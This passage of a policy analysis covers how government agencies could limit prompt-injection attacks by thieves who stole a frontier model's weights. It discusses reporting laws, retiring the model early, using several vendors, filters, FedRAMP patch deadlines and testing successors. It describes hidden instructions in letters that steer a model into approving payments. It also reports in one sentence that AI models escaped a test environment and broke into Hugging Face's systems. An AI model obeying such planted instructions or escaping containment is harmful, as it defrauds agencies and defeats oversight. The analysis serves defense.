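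New York's RAISE Act originally set a lower threshold, making the theft of weights reportable if it provided clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to National Law Review. The amended version, which the governor signed on March 27, 2026, counts unauthorized access to weights only if it results in death or injury, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that developers will have 72 hours to report from January 1, 2027, compared with 15 days in California.

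Using a stolen model to divert farm grants would never meet either state's threshold. If the model led to a death, the report would come after the attack had worked. New York developers will report to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and not to the federal agencies that run the model. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the required contents of a report, including the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. The list doesn't include which customers still use the stolen version.

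A developer might warn agencies anyway to protect its government business, or keep quiet for the same reason, especially if it suspected a theft but couldn't prove one. A duty to report confidentially to the agencies running V would have few downsides compared with a public announcement. The duty would produce some false alarms, though, and an agency that had dropped a good model over one might take the next warning less seriously.

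### Retiring a stolen version early

Once an agency knows about a theft, the simplest defense is to stop using V. GSA's October clause makes this easier by letting the government suspend use of a model at any time. The June draft had tied suspension to performance problems, which a stolen model may not have.

The time saved by switching to the successor early depends almost entirely on how soon the theft is discovered. Suppose government runs V from day 42 to day 222, and an attack is ready on day 90 and would normally stay useful for 132 days. If the agency learns of the theft on day 100 and switches two weeks later, the attack is useful for only 24 days. If the agency learns of it on day 200, the switch saves just eight days, and if nobody discovers the theft, the attack stays useful for the full 132.

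The agency gains less if the attack partly works on the successor. If the attack were 36% as successful on the successor, as the Gemini comparison suggests, the 108 days saved in the faster case would reduce exposure by the equivalent of about 69 days of the attack at full strength.

It would be safer to move the most exposed applications off V before announcing its retirement, starting with those that read outsiders' mail and can approve payments. Axelrod and Iliev's model of cyber conflict implies that an attacker should wait for a better moment only while the attack is likely to keep working. If the provider announces that V will retire in two weeks because of a theft, a patient attacker has a strong reason to strike at once.

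Early retirement causes little disruption if a tested successor is already running in the same cloud, but a lot if the office has nothing to move to. The grants agency could have staff read the letters again for a few weeks, though payments would be late. A military office that uses V to sort more intelligence than its analysts can read might decide that losing the model is worse than the small chance of an attack. The Pentagon took more than six months to move away from Claude, which shows how slow a switch can be without a replacement ready.

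### Several vendors side by side

An office that already uses two companies' models can drop one overnight. This is the strongest security argument for having several vendors, and it holds even if the models are equally resistant to attack. But a contract with a second vendor doesn't help much if the application's instructions, filters and tests were all written for V.

Using both models every day can also make a single attack less reliable, depending on how the office divides the work. Suppose an attack succeeds 60% of the time on V and 10% of the time on another company's model. If the office sends half its letters to each model at random, the attack works 35% of the time, and the attacker can raise the odds by sending more letters. If both models process every letter and a person checks any disagreement, the attack works only if it causes the same error in both, which happens at most 10%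 of the time.

These rates are invented, and an attacker with more resources could do much better. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, attacks that beat the most resistant model often worked on the others too. If V is the stronger of the two models, a second check by the weaker one may therefore catch few of the attacks that beat V.

Double reading also roughly doubles the computing bill, and two models will often disagree about messy handwriting even when there is no attack. Staff have to spend time on every disagreement, and after a hundred harmless ones they may stop looking closely.

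Splitting the work also makes the office depend on two companies to protect their weights, and a thief who steals either model could use it to attack the office. If staff can choose which model reads a document, as on GenAI.mil, the office may be only as safe as the least resistant model. Using several vendors therefore protects an office better when one model is kept in reserve or checks the other's work than when each handles its own share alone.

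### Filters and faster fixes

A provider can strengthen the filters around V without changing its weights, and FedRAMP's rules make small filter updates easy. Under those rules, updates to security signatures, the patterns that security software uses to recognize known attacks, count as routine maintenance and need no formal notice. Adding a newly discovered hidden instruction to a filter's list looks similar. A new filtering service that sends farmers' letters to an outside company would be a much bigger change and could require six weeks' notice.

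A filter update could block an attack within a day, faster than any model replacement is likely to. But the provider has to know what to filter for, and a thief who prepares an attack in private gives it no example to work from. If the provider knows that V's weights were stolen, it can search V for the same weaknesses, using the same access the thief has, and build filters against what it finds, though it may not find the thief's attack.

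Stricter filters also block legitimate work. A farmer might write to the grants agency, "please disregard my earlier application and approve this one," and a filter might flag this ordinary request as a hidden instruction. If the agency then sets the letter aside, the farmer waits longer for the money. Removing the model's access to payments is more dependable, but staff then have to do some of the work the agency wanted to automate.

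FedRAMP has begun to press providers to fix ordinary software flaws much faster. It expects them to mitigate serious flaws in internet-facing systems within two to four days. In July 2026 its director, Pete Waterman, responded to companies that said they lacked the resources to do this. He said that companies unable to fix dangerous vulnerabilities quickly should not sell to federal agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). He spoke after AI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, an incident that also involved OpenAI.

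It is unclear whether this expectation covers a model that follows hidden instructions. If it does, a provider could meet it by adding a filter or switching off one of the model's tools, but it could not train a new model in four days. Even the software around a model can take far longer than that to repair. Microsoft needed four months to fix EchoLeak.

The companies' objection has some merit. A small firm that sells an application built on someone else's model can't change the weights and may not control the filters. If many such firms leave the federal market, agencies will have fewer alternatives when they need to drop a stolen model. But a firm that can't respond to a known flaw within days would probably be a poor backup in an emergency.

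### The case for waiting

A new version can be worse than the old one for an office's purposes. In Chen, Zaharia and Zou's comparison of GPT-4 versions, the share of the model's code that ran without editing fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June, largely because the newer version had started adding formatting marks around the code. A person could delete the marks in seconds, but an automated system that had worked in March would have failed in June. An office that tested the June version before switching would have noticed the problem.

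New versions can also be easier to attack, as Franco's tests suggested for Fable 5.1. GSA evidently takes the possibility seriously, since its October clause requires contractors to report material weakening of a model's guardrails. But contractors have seven days to report it, so an agency that switched to a new version on the day it arrived could be using a weakened model before it received the report.

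Some systems need a stable model for reasons unrelated to attackers. If a farmer appeals against a refused grant, the agency may have to show how it reached the decision, which is easier if it can still run the same version. Staff also learn where a model tends to go wrong. An analyst who knows that V confuses two similar place names will check for that error, but has to learn from scratch which errors the successor makes. For a system that helps select military targets, each change of model could justify repeating much of the original testing.

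Waiting also lets the public find a new model's weaknesses first. Within weeks of a release, thousands of people will have tried to jailbreak it, and the developer can add filters against what they find. An agency that switches a month later benefits from this work, but it spends an extra month exposed to anyone who has stolen V's weights. Which danger is greater depends on whether anyone has stolen them, and there is no public case of a stolen frontier model. An agency with no sign of a theft could reasonably wait a few weeks.

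Hegseth took the opposite view in his memo, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was thinking of military competition more than of stolen weights, and a commander who needs the best available model may agree with him. The argument is weaker for an office that summarizes letters, because V already does that adequately.

ProPublica's investigation of FedRAMP gives reason to doubt that anybody uses the time in a slow review to look hard at the product, as defenders of slow review also assume. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that in late 2024, reviewers found that Microsoft had not properly documented the security of GCC High, a cloud service for sensitive government data. For years, Microsoft had failed to explain fully how it protected data as it moved between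 servers. An internal report described a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture", but FedRAMP authorized the service anyway.

The case involves one product and isn't direct evidence about AI models. The reviewers did their job by noticing and reporting that documents were missing. But years of review ended in an approval that left their main question unanswered, so a long wait is poor evidence of a thorough check. Dudley and Burke also point to a conflict of interest, since the company under review hires and pays the outside firm that assesses it. FedRAMP's newer 20x track emphasizes automated tests, which may reduce the reliance on written explanations, but it doesn't change who pays the assessor.

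An agency has to run its own tests to find out whether a successor adds stray marks to its code or obeys instructions in a scanned form, because even a flawless FedRAMP review wouldn't reveal these problems. It can start testing before the successor reaches the government cloud. The grants agency could write a few hundred made-up letters from farmers, some with hidden instructions, and run them through the successor in the commercial cloud on the day of its public release. The letters would contain no government data, so the agency could finish most of its testing while the provider was still installing the model in the government cloud.
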